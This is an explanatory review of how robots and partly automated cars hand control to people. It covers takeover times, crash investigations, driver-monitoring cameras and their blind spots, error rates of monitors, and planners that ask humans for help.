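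Some indicators describe the vehicle, such as its sideways acceleration, its position in the lane and whether it hits anything. A common one is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to another object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 30 metres behind one that is travelling 10 m/s slower has a time to collision of three seconds. Other indicators describe the driver, such as heart rate or answers to a workload questionnaire. Each can mislead by itself. For example, slamming on the brakes can preserve a long time to collision with the car in front, but it is uncomfortable and creates a hazard for the car behind.

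Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, measured whether drivers crashed after a takeover request. They recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 to ride in a simulated Level 3 car at 110 km/h while reading text on a side screen. After about six minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary one, and the car issued a takeover request eight seconds before it would reach the stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were coming up in the left-hand lane, and within three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot. Of the 113 people in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into that first car.

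These drivers had enough time to stop. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 244 metres in eight seconds and needs about 58 for a hard stop, so a driver could have waited six seconds and still braked in time. Many changed lanes without knowing what was beside them. Those who avoided a crash remembered more of the surrounding vehicles, and 41 of these 63 drivers stopped or slowed sharply until both fast cars had passed. In a scene like this, a prompt to brake first might help more than another two seconds. The researchers chose the scenario because about half the drivers in an earlier study had failed it, so 44 per cent is not a typical crash rate. They also excluded five people for technical problems or improper takeovers, which included failing to respond.

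Schnebelen and colleagues also tested whether individual abilities predicted who would crash. Their best model used 5 of 15 measures and classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly, compared with 56 per cent for simply predicting that nobody would crash. Drivers did better if they were good at remembering a sequence of positions, could follow a moving target closely with a mouse, or drove more each year. Those who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses crashed more often, perhaps because they had concentrated harder on the reading. The researchers chose this model from 32,767 combinations of measures using the same 113 people, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. It is not accurate enough to be used for deciding who may use such a car.

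### Predicting one driver's time

If people differ this much, a car might estimate how long its own driver will need. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. Statistical models relate takeover time to factors such as traffic density and the driver's other task. Machine-learning models find patterns in larger datasets, including eye movements and heart rate. Cognitive models simulate how the driver perceives, decides and moves.

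The machine-learning models that predict a time in seconds were wrong by 0.15 to 1.25 seconds on average. In the lognormal illustration, guessing the median of 2.7 seconds for every driver would give an average error of about 1.1 seconds. The comparison is rough because the spread differs between experiments, but an average error of 0.9 seconds looks like a small improvement on that guess. An error of 0.15 seconds would be a large improvement if it held up on the road. Wu and colleagues doubt that it would, because researchers trained most of the models on simulator data, and few of the models deal well with differences between individuals.

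Average error is also the wrong target for safety, because a model that is accurate for 99 alert drivers and wrong by five seconds for one drowsy driver still has a low average error. A model trained only on people who responded cannot learn to predict that someone will fail to respond.

Liang and colleagues consider the driver's gaze and physical readiness, such as where the hands are, the best-established inputs. A car could use them to request a takeover earlier when the driver is holding a tablet, but only if it knows of the limit in advance, as it would for a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area. It can't give earlier warning of a lorry that has just shed its load, so it must already be driving slowly enough for the driver, in their current state, to take over in time.

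### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. Simulator realism made no significant difference in their model, but with so few real-car studies, that is weak evidence that simulator results apply to real cars. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in experiments. The manufacturers' own means ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers in these records may have been watching the road, in which case the gap reflects their task more than the difference between real cars and simulators.

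Takeover times measured in a simulator can be longer or shorter than those on the road. Participants can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry. But they also know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen within the hour, which keeps them readier than a commuter would be. No single correction can therefore convert simulator times into road times. Zhang and colleagues argue that an effect found in a simulator is likely to have the same direction on the road, even if its size differs. Designers can therefore use simulator results to rule out handheld tasks, but they need road trials before settling on a number of seconds.

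### Warnings that come too late, or never

In a silent failure, the robot doesn't ask the person to take over, so the designer can't give them more time by making the request earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, people responded 0.58 seconds faster on average when they got a takeover request. The full benefit of a request is probably larger, because the averages include only people who noticed the problem and reacted.

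In a crash in December 2022, most of the time available for a takeover went unused. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports from the crash log that a car in Level 2 mode was approaching roadworks at 11 p.m. on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. Ten seconds before the collision, it was 250 metres from the site and nothing blocked the view. The car gave no warning, and the driver took control only 1.5 seconds before hitting a construction vehicle. In a crash two months earlier, another car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. Its software stopped steering 2.4 seconds before impact, again without warning, and the driver acted with 0.75 seconds left.

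Li and colleagues then recreated both situations with two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a test track in Sichuan. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test. On the sharper of two curves, with a radius of 250 metres, both drifted out of the lane at 120 km/h. When the cars gave lane-departure warnings, these came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane, and 0.47 seconds before the other did in its single case. The shortest of the 520 group average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds. The cars also switched off lane-keeping at the moment of the warning.

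At 60 km/h, neither car recognised or warned the driver about a stationary overturned vehicle, traffic cone or cardboard box. One stopped for an upright stationary car, but the other drove towards it without warning until the test driver stepped in. When the cars did recognise an obstacle, they warned the driver an average of 3.79 and 2.95 seconds before a collision would have happened. These were Level 2 cars, so the manufacturers had not promised enough time for a standby operator, but a driver who relies on the warnings gets very little time.

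Li and colleagues use these tests to derive minimum times of 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering, which are poor targets for a designer. The braking figure includes 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues, which is an average, so many people are slower. The other 1.40 seconds is the time the test drivers had left when they took over at the last moment. The steering figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning that one car gave, so it partly reflects that car's shortcomings. The drivers were also young and experienced, and they knew what to expect.

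### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

AFP (2025) reported that a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui Province, China, on 29 March 2025, killing the three college students inside. The car was driving itself under supervision, in a mode Xiaomi calls Navigate on Autopilot. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. The timeline comes from preliminary data that Xiaomi published, as reported by Zhu in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

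| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving begins, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" alert; the car starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right, with the brake at 38 per cent |
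| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver responded about one second after the alert, faster than most of the averages in the experiments. In the lognormal illustration, only about 2 per cent of people respond that quickly. But according to the log, the impact came two to four seconds after the alert. At 116 km/h the car covered 32 metres each second and needed about 65 metres for a hard stop. A driver who reacted after one second and braked as hard as possible would have needed about three seconds' warning to stop in time. A driver with the average response of 2.72 seconds would have needed nearly five.

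In the published data, the brake pedal was never more than 38 per cent down, so harder braking might have reduced the force of the impact. It is not clear from the log whether the driver had understood what lay ahead. The log also comes from a company with a stake in the outcome, and the car's owner, whose fiancée was among the dead, told reporters he was sceptical of the company's account. After the crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to describe Level 2 systems as "autonomous driving", according to Caixin Global's *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash* (2025). That may make drivers more watchful, but it doesn't lengthen a time allowance of two to four seconds.

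### Other robots

For any moving robot, the time a person has to take over is roughly the distance at which the robot recognises a problem divided by its speed. A pavement delivery robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and recognises an obstacle 15 metres away gives a person ten seconds. A car at 120 km/h would have to recognise the obstacle from 333 metres away to give the same time.

A robot can also give the person more time by slowing down as it asks them to take over. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 60 km/h, the same 333 metres last almost 16 seconds instead of 10. For a robot arm, the time allowed depends on its task. The arm can pause for minutes over an empty table but not while it tips a cup towards someone's mouth.

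The drivers' times do not transfer to other robots, least of all to those with a remote operator, who starts with no knowledge of the scene and may be dealing with another robot. The patterns in these times are more likely to hold, since busy hands, a lack of practice and a signal on an unwatched screen would slow anyone down. Designers of other robots should therefore measure response times in the job itself, on people's first attempts, and record every request that goes unanswered.

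## Detecting whether the person is available

Some operators will not respond however much time they get, so a robot that depends on a person needs to check beforehand whether that person can take over. Sensors measure this only indirectly, through signs that usually accompany availability, such as a hand on the wheel or a gaze towards the road. A designer has to know when those signs are misleading.

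### What each sensor picks up

A car can check for a driver's hands by measuring torque, the slight twisting force that resting hands apply to the steering wheel. In the hands-required mode of Ford's BlueCruise, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque, according to the NTSB. A driver can pass this check with one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in the other. A weight fixed to the rim can also defeat it, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, now tries such weights in its tests. The NTSB has urged six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

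Seat sensors and buckle switches detect whether someone is in the seat. A camera can also detect posture, which may show that the driver has slumped or turned towards the back seat. None of these signals can distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is sitting upright and daydreaming.

Cameras aimed at the face give the car more information. Software estimates which way the head points, and often the eyes too, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the road, a mirror or the centre screen. *Owl and Lizard* (2015) tested such software on 40 drivers with six zones. Using both head and eyes, it chose the right zone for 94.6 per cent of images, excluding those in which it found no face or could not decide. Most of its errors were dangerous, because it labelled a driver who was looking elsewhere as looking at the road. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*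 (2024) reported 98 per cent accuracy with nine zones, about five points better than with head position alone.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size change with effort and arousal, so they might reveal that a person is drowsy even when their eyes are open. But a fast pulse can come from a hard task or an argument on the phone, and pupils also shrink in bright light. Researchers collect more of these signals than they have shown to be useful. Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026), in *HRI-SA*, had 30 robot operators wear a smartwatch that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement, but did not use these data in their first attempt to detect lapses.

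A remote operator's clicks and joystick movements are easy to record, and an operator who has just turned the map is evidently at the desk. Inactivity is ambiguous, because a supervisor whose robots are doing well has nothing to do. Ford's drowsiness detector has a similar problem. It looks for irregular steering, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand, not while BlueCruise is steering.

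Finally, a robot can ask the person questions. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a task and questioning people about the scene. This comes closest to measuring what an operator knows, but it interrupts the work and covers only that moment. Requiring the operator to press a button every few minutes interrupts less but shows only that the operator can press it. Planning software can also infer alertness from how earlier requests turned out.

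### Looking without noticing

Cameras have become good at measuring where people look, but people don't always notice what they look at. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) used a simple gaze rule as a baseline for its own method. The rule counted drivers as aware of an object if their gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. It scored about 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second baseline, which learned from human judgements of what the driver had looked at, was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

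Such a rule can fail in both directions. People can be aware of something they are not looking at, because they notice large objects at the edge of their vision and remember what they saw a few seconds ago. They can also look at something and not grasp that they must act. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, and that the NTSB cites, drivers supervised a highly reliable car for half an hour before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object, apparently expecting the car to deal with it.

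Displays that overlay the scene add another difficulty, because a person can face the right way and still be reading the overlay. In one study, augmented-reality headsets guided 30 volunteers through resuscitation during simulated emergencies. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) counted a volunteer as having good awareness only if they answered questions about what had happened and what it meant, then gave a sensible decision that matched their behaviour. I3T Lab's *New Publication* (2025) reports that volunteers who lost awareness fixed their gaze more on the virtual content. A model that analysed the pattern of their gaze over time predicted awareness with 83 per cent accuracy. The pattern therefore seems more informative than any single glance, at least for people doing this one task.

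### Driver monitoring in hands-free cars

The most detailed evidence on how monitoring fails comes from the NTSB's investigation of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, completed in March 2026. Both cars had a camera on the steering column. If the driver looked away for five seconds without a break, the system gave a warning, then louder alerts, and finally braked. Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back for 0.2 seconds would never get a warning, despite watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

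The San Antonio driver behaved similarly. In the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

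Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses a stricter test. For top marks, a car must detect when the driver looks away for more than three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to this standard would probably have flagged the San Antonio driver before the crash, though two earlier warnings had not changed his behaviour.

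In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated a man of similar height in an identical parked car and had him hold a phone there. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as on the road, whether he held it upright or sideways. The camera was below the phone, which was out of its view.

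This driver was also drunk, and the camera system was not designed to detect impairment. The NTSB repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol. It also asked Ford to count short distractions over a longer period and to detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Ford replied that investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026). That is compatible with the findings, since the monitor worked as Ford designed it. CBT News reports that the board believes the crashes would have happened even with an updated version.

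Drivers can get past a monitor without trying to cheat it. Several on-road studies cited by the NTSB found that people using such systems handle phones and screens more, and look away for longer, than when they drive manually. People reading a screen glance up briefly anyway, and those glances satisfy the timer. Some drivers also evade monitors deliberately, for example by putting weights on the steering wheel. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, and the NTSB's vice chair says in the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* that designs can therefore vary greatly.

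### Checking before handing over control

A remote robot can use a camera to decide whether to give its operator control. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, improved an earlier controller that switched a robot between driving itself and being driven by joystick. The old version compared the robot's progress with that of an idealised navigator and could switch control when the robot fell too far behind, even if the operator was busy. The new version also used an ordinary webcam to estimate how far the operator's head was turned. If the operator was facing away from the screen, the software kept or took control.

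Eight people each did the same task with both controllers. They guided a simulated robot around an arena of about 24 by 24 metres and counted the cardboard boxes at set points. At one stage, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors. During an overlapping period, participants also had to say whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes on a second laptop were identical or mirror images. The researchers told them to give the shapes priority.

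| Average per person | Earlier controller | With webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the exploration | 242 s | 243.5 s |
| Correct answers about the shapes | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 30.4 |
| Changes of control | 6.4 | 5.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with eight people only a very large one would have been. The researchers' observations are more informative. Unlike the new controller, the old one handed over the robot while people were working on the shapes, and some of them complained.

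The setting made distraction easy to detect with a webcam, because the distraction was on another screen and people had to turn their heads to see it. The system would have counted an operator daydreaming in front of the right screen as available. The new controller also left the software driving when its sensors were unreliable. That does little harm in a simulation where the robot counts boxes, but a real robot might do better to stop when the operator is too busy to take over.

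### Estimating what the operator knows

Later work tries to estimate situation awareness itself. Arsha Ali, Lionel Robert and Dawn Tilbury did so in 2025 as part of a University of Michigan project on teams of people and ground robots, outlined in the Automotive Research Center's *Estimating and Calibrating Situation Awareness for Improving Human-Robot Teaming Performance*. Senaratne and colleagues describe the experiment, in which people supervised two robots in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Ali and colleagues labelled awareness as high or low by whether help requests occurred at points that called for intervention. A statistical model then predicted the label from eye movements and activity in a second task, and was right 74 per cent of the time.

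Senaratne and colleagues have several reservations about this result. The analysis used only the moments just before an intervention point and left out the stretches when the robots needed no help. The model may also have been tested on people whose data had helped to train it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. Accuracy is also a poor measure when lapses are rare. In Senaratne and colleagues' own data, a monitor that never reported a lapse would be right 84 per cent of the time.

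In Senaratne and colleagues' study, 30 participants explored a simulated tunnel with one robot and a cave with two. The robots sent pictures of possible signs of casualties, such as helmets and phones, for the participants to check. The researchers counted a lapse whenever a picture had gone unchecked for more than 30 seconds. Models estimated every five seconds whether a lapse was under way, and each was tested on people who were not in its training data. The first row of the table gives a cruder result, and the other rows give the best model for each kind of information.

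| Information used | Lapses caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures waiting, as most models used it | 100% | 42% |
| Pictures waiting, best model | 74% | 67% |
| Eye tracking | 89% | 57% |
| Both | 92% | 73% |

Eight of the ten models given only information about the waiting pictures produced identical results, presumably because they raised an alarm whenever anything was waiting. Eye tracking helped remove the false alarms. However, the paper prints the same figures for the best eye-tracking model and for a different model that used both kinds of information, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The next-best eye-tracking model detected 70 per cent of lapses, and 59 per cent of its alarms were correct.

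An interface could detect this particular lapse by timing how long each picture goes unopened. An eye tracker would be more useful for lapses that a clock can't catch, such as failing to see that a robot has taken a wrong turn. The dataset includes those, but Senaratne and colleagues have not yet tried to detect them. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025) distinguishes awareness that comes late from awareness that is lost, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive. A monitor that can detect late awareness may not be able to recognise an operator who looked promptly but misunderstood.

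### How far to believe the monitor

Suppose an operator is unavailable 10 per cent of the time. A monitor catches 90 per cent of those moments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. This is slightly better than the best model in the table, which wrongly flagged roughly 6 per cent. In 1,000 moments, the monitor gives these readings:

| | Reading: unavailable | Reading: available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
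| Operator really unavailable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Operator really available | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 45 are false, which is one in three. Of the 865 "available" readings, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2 per cent. In general, if u is the share of time the operator is unavailable, c the share of those moments the monitor catches and f the share of other moments it wrongly flags, then

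share of alarms that are false = (1 − u)f / [(1 − u)f + uc].

The same monitor's error rates change with how often the operator is unavailable. If the operator is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the alarms are false and 0.1 per cent of the "available" readings are wrong. If the operator is unavailable 30 per cent of the time, 11 per cent of the alarms are false and 4.3 per cent of the "available" readings are wrong. A designer therefore can't judge a monitor by its catch rate without also estimating how often people are unavailable in that job.

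Misses tend to cluster, but the arithmetic treats them as random. The Ford camera would have misread a phone on top of the wheel for as long as the driver held it there, so checking again a second later would not have helped. A second sensor helps only if it fails under different conditions. A camera that looks for a phone in the hand would complement one that tracks gaze, while a second gaze camera in the same place would add little.

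### What each error costs

If a monitor fails to detect that the operator is unavailable, the robot may hand control to someone who can't use it, or keep relying on a supervisor who isn't watching. False alarms cause unnecessary alerts or stops, and they also lead people to ignore alarms. Participants in Senaratne and colleagues' study said that robot interfaces often alert them to problems they are already dealing with, and that this makes them miss the alerts that matter.

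In the example, the operator is unavailable in two out of three cases after an alarm, so withholding control is worthwhile unless a needless refusal does more than twice as much harm as a bad handover. After an "available" reading, the odds are about 86 to 1 that the operator really is available, so the robot shouldn't rely on that reading if a bad handover does more than 86 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The difference could easily be even larger than that at motorway speed, whereas for a delivery robot on an empty pavement the two errors may do about equal harm.

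A monitor can also respond in steps, starting with a mild warning. A soft chime does little harm if it is wrong one time in three, but a mistaken emergency stop in traffic is dangerous. Ford's system escalated in this way, from a visual warning to braking. Its weakness was that it accepted a glance at the road as evidence of attention and went back to the first step.

### Privacy and surveillance

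A camera that checks whether a driver is awake also records the driver's face, and often other data. Ford's system stored a picture of each driver two seconds before impact, along with several seconds of gaze data. Drivers must agree to share data with Ford before they first use BlueCruise, but they can later withdraw consent and keep the feature. Without these records, the NTSB could not have shown that the monitor had failed, and it wants carmakers to record more about how these systems operate. The EU's 2019 vehicle-safety regulation, by contrast, requires distraction and drowsiness monitors to delete their data immediately after processing and forbids giving it to third parties.

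Employees have less choice than drivers about being monitored. A remote operator may face a camera for a whole shift, and refusing may mean losing the job. An employer could use the same recordings to rank workers or to blame one of them after an accident. Physiological sensors are even more intrusive, since a heart-rate record can reveal illness. Tying pay to gaze also makes monitoring less useful for safety, because operators will learn to keep their eyes on the screen, and their gaze will then be a less reliable sign of attention.

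The Tempe crash showed what can happen when a company seldom checks on its operators. The strongest objections to monitoring them concern what happens to the data afterwards, and a designer can meet many of these. A robot deciding whether to hand over control needs only a current estimate of the operator's availability, not a name or a stored video. The webcam controller used only the angle of the operator's head, and such software can run on the operator's own computer and discard each image. Keeping a few seconds of data after a crash, under rules agreed with the staff beforehand, would preserve most of what investigators need.

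## Planning the robot's actions when help may not come

A monitor estimates whether the operator is available, and the planner, the software that chooses the robot's actions, uses that estimate to decide what to do. The robot can ask for help now, ask before it needs help, take another route or carry on alone. How good the planner's choices are depends on how accurate its designer's assumptions about the operator are.

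### Choosing under uncertainty

Planners often treat such a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or cost of each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state, however the robot got there. A policy assigns an action to every state. To find the best policy, the planner works out the value V of each state, which is the total reward the robot can expect from that point on:

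V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, the sum is over all possible next states, and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot finds the pavement blocked. A detour takes six minutes, while an operator who answers can get the robot through in one. If nobody answers within three minutes, the robot takes the detour anyway, taking nine minutes in all. If p is the chance of an answer, asking takes p + 9(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than six only if p is above 0.375. A planner that assumes help always comes sets p to 1 and always asks. If the true chance is 0.25, asking takes seven minutes on average, so the robot would do better to take the detour immediately.

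The planner usually can't observe whether the operator is at the desk. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by replacing the unknown state with a belief, the probability the planner assigns to each possibility. The planner updates this belief after each observation, including when a request gets no answer. If the operator is at the desk 80 per cent of the time and answers 90 per cent of requests when there, the first request has a 72 per cent chance of an answer, so the robot should ask. If no answer comes, the probability that the operator is there falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or 0.29. A second request would then have only a 26 per cent chance of an answer, so the robot should take the detour. A planner that still assumed a 72 per cent chance after each unanswered request would keep asking even when the operator was away.

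Solving a POMDP exactly is hard because the number of possible beliefs is infinite. Many planners therefore simulate a large number of possible futures from the current belief and choose the action that does best on average.

### Robots that assume a helper

Many robots that ask for help estimate their own competence but not the person's. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) trained a robot to decide at each step whether to continue by itself or hand control to an expert. Alone, the robot's existing navigation software reached its goal in 52 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar simulated buildings. A second program learned when to ask, and was rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for using the expert. At a moderate penalty, the expert took 30 per cent of the steps and success rose to 91 per cent. At twice that penalty, the expert took 13 per cent of the steps and success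 was 62 per cent.

The expert was a program that calculated the shortest path and was always available. In a second test, a real person with a joystick took that role in a virtual copy of a university building. The robot alone reached its goal in 9 per cent of 100 attempts, compared with 93 per cent with the expert, who took 23 per cent of the steps. If the expert were away for one trip in five, the overall rate would fall to about 76 per cent. The software would also not have learned what to do on those trips, because every request in training got an answer. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* reports up to seven times the success rate in unfamiliar places, also with a simulated assistant.

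*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns how much it may do alone. Its four levels of autonomy are leaving the task to the person, acting after getting approval, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The robot records approvals, refusals and overrides, and moves towards the level with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for the person's effort.

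In the example Basich and colleagues work through, the person either approves or refuses every request, so no request goes unanswered. When the robot acts under supervision, the absence of an override counts in its favour, which is reasonable if the supervisor is watching. But the complacent participants in the flight-simulator experiment of 1993 caught only about a third of the automation's failures. Under such a supervisor, a robot that made mistakes in 9 per cent of its actions would be overridden in about 3 per cent, and its error rate would appear to be a third of what it is. Basich and colleagues require the robot to get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy it is not yet allowed to use, but this limits the damage only if that person checks more carefully than the supervisor did. They left the handover out of the model to keep it simple.

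### Finding someone who can help

CoBots are wheeled robots that deliver messages and objects at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They have no arms, so someone else has to press the lift buttons. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, wrote a planner that chooses whether to wait at the lift or fetch someone from an office. In slightly simplified form, the expected cost of trying an office is

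travel + α × [asking + w × (walk back + (1 − e) × (failure + replanning)) + (1 − w) × replanning] + (1 − α) × replanning,

where α is the chance that the person is in, w the chance that they agree and e the chance that their help works. With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, a visit leads to successful help only 38 per cent of the time. The planner lowers w if the person is busy, or if the robot has asked them recently or often. It also adds a cost for the chance that the helper finds someone else already waiting at the lift. In a survey of 50 people, 69 per cent said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, but only 47 per cent if they had turned out to be unnecessary.

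Computing an exact answer would take too long because the planner would have to consider every order in which the robot might visit the offices. It therefore uses a fixed penalty for failure and picks the office with the lowest total penalty to try next.

The robot also has to decide how long to wait at the lift before going to fetch someone. If people arrive at random, the expected remaining wait is the same after ten minutes as after one, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, the robot never has a reason to leave. Rosenthal and Veloso instead borrowed a rule for deciding whether to rent or buy skis. The robot waits for as long as fetching someone would take, and then goes. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot needs at most six minutes in total, twice as long as if it had gone at once.

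In simulations with 28 offices, robots that only waited for help got it after an average of five minutes on one floor and ten on another. Robots that went straight to the offices nearly always found help within three minutes but interrupted someone every time. The mixed strategy's times fell between these, and it cut office visits by half on the first floor and by 20 per cent on the second. If people arrived at random, a robot waiting three minutes would meet someone 45 per cent of the time on the first floor and 26 per cent on the second, which roughly matches those reductions.

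At first, the real robot did better than the simulation. People were curious and followed it around, so it completed 66 trips between floors by waiting at the lift, for an average of one minute. Once the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before giving up and looking for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes they expected if the robot only waited, but the 190 seconds exclude the trip to the office. A designer who measured people's helpfulness in the first weeks would have overestimated how much help the robot would get later.

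People also differ in how reliably they help, and a robot can learn these differences. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, proposed estimating how often each helper is available and how often they are right. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, also accounted for how busy the person is. They had 140 people do computer maintenance in a virtual office while a robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Participants gave correct help on 29 per cent of 1,260 requests, clicked "can't help" on 21 per cent and ignored 45 per cent.

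In the model that Nanavati and colleagues fitted to these data, the average person helps about 49 per cent of the time when free. Someone with barely enough time for their own task helps about 7 per cent of the time if the robot asks at one meeting in five. Helpfulness varies just as much between people. Someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 92 per cent of the time when free, and someone one standard deviation less helpful would help only 8 per cent of the time.

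The planner first assumes that a person is of average helpfulness, then updates this estimate after each response. The model still mispredicted 22 per cent of responses, so the researchers made the updates cautious. In a second experiment, 100 people each met two robots, one with this planner and one with a simpler version. The table gives averages over 20 meetings with each robot.

| What the planner took into account | Requests | Helped | Refused or ignored |
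|---|---|---|---|
| The person's helpfulness and busyness | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Busyness only | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Helpfulness only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

About half the full planner's requests got help, compared with a third for the simpler ones. The participants' task was computer maintenance, and helping the cartoon robot was optional, so an operator whose job is to answer requests would probably respond more often. Nanavati and colleagues warn that a robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people, and that this could burden women in particular. They suggest penalising repeated requests to the same person.

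### An operator who answers about half the questions

Operators who have agreed to help also leave questions unanswered. In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated drone that searched a square kilometre for a moving target. A remote operator could watch seven cameras, sketch landmarks on a map and answer questions such as whether the target was north of the farm. The planner updated its estimate of the target's location with each answer. It also accounted for the probability that the operator would not reply or would be wrong, and treated both probabilities as known in advance and constant.

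The planner's scoring gave 100 points for catching the target and subtracted 1 for each question. The drone could ask and move in the same step, so it never had to hover while waiting for a reply. Each of the 36 participants tried three ways of working, with up to 15 minutes per search.

| Way of working | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| Drone alone | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Person only answers questions | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |
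| Person only volunteers information | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Person does both | 35 of 36 (97.2%) |

The paper's own table gives 45.5 per cent for the drone alone, but no number of successes in 40 runs produces that figure.

Participants answered 57 per cent of the drone's questions on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The share they answered had no clear relation to how well they did. One person answered 31 per cent and caught the target in 188 seconds, while another answered 80 per cent and took 168. People who gave more accurate information did somewhat better. A few good answers may be enough for this task, because each one can rule out a large part of the map. Some participants said they had trouble noticing the questions, so the response rate partly reflects the interface.

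In earlier simulations, Burks and colleagues varied both the person's true availability and the availability the planner assumed. Captures rose with true availability, while the assumed value made little difference. This is encouraging for a designer who can only guess how often the operator will answer. The result probably holds because the drone loses little when a question goes unanswered, whereas a CoBot at the lift can do nothing until someone responds.

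### Staying where someone can still take over

A car that reaches the end of its mapped area can't simply drive on if nobody responds to its takeover request. In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) proposed that planners should protect the robot's ability to reach its goal. A robot is in a live state if it can still reach the goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end if it can't reach it even with help. NASA's Curiosity rover enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, then waits for engineers to send a new plan. A Mars rover is at a dead end if its battery is flat and can no longer be recharged.

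A system is strong if it always stays in a safe state, given a particular model of how the person behaves, and weak otherwise. Zilberstein suggests making safety the planner's first priority and cost its second. The planner can then work out a small part of the plan completely enough to be sure of avoiding dead ends, even if it has not worked out the whole route.

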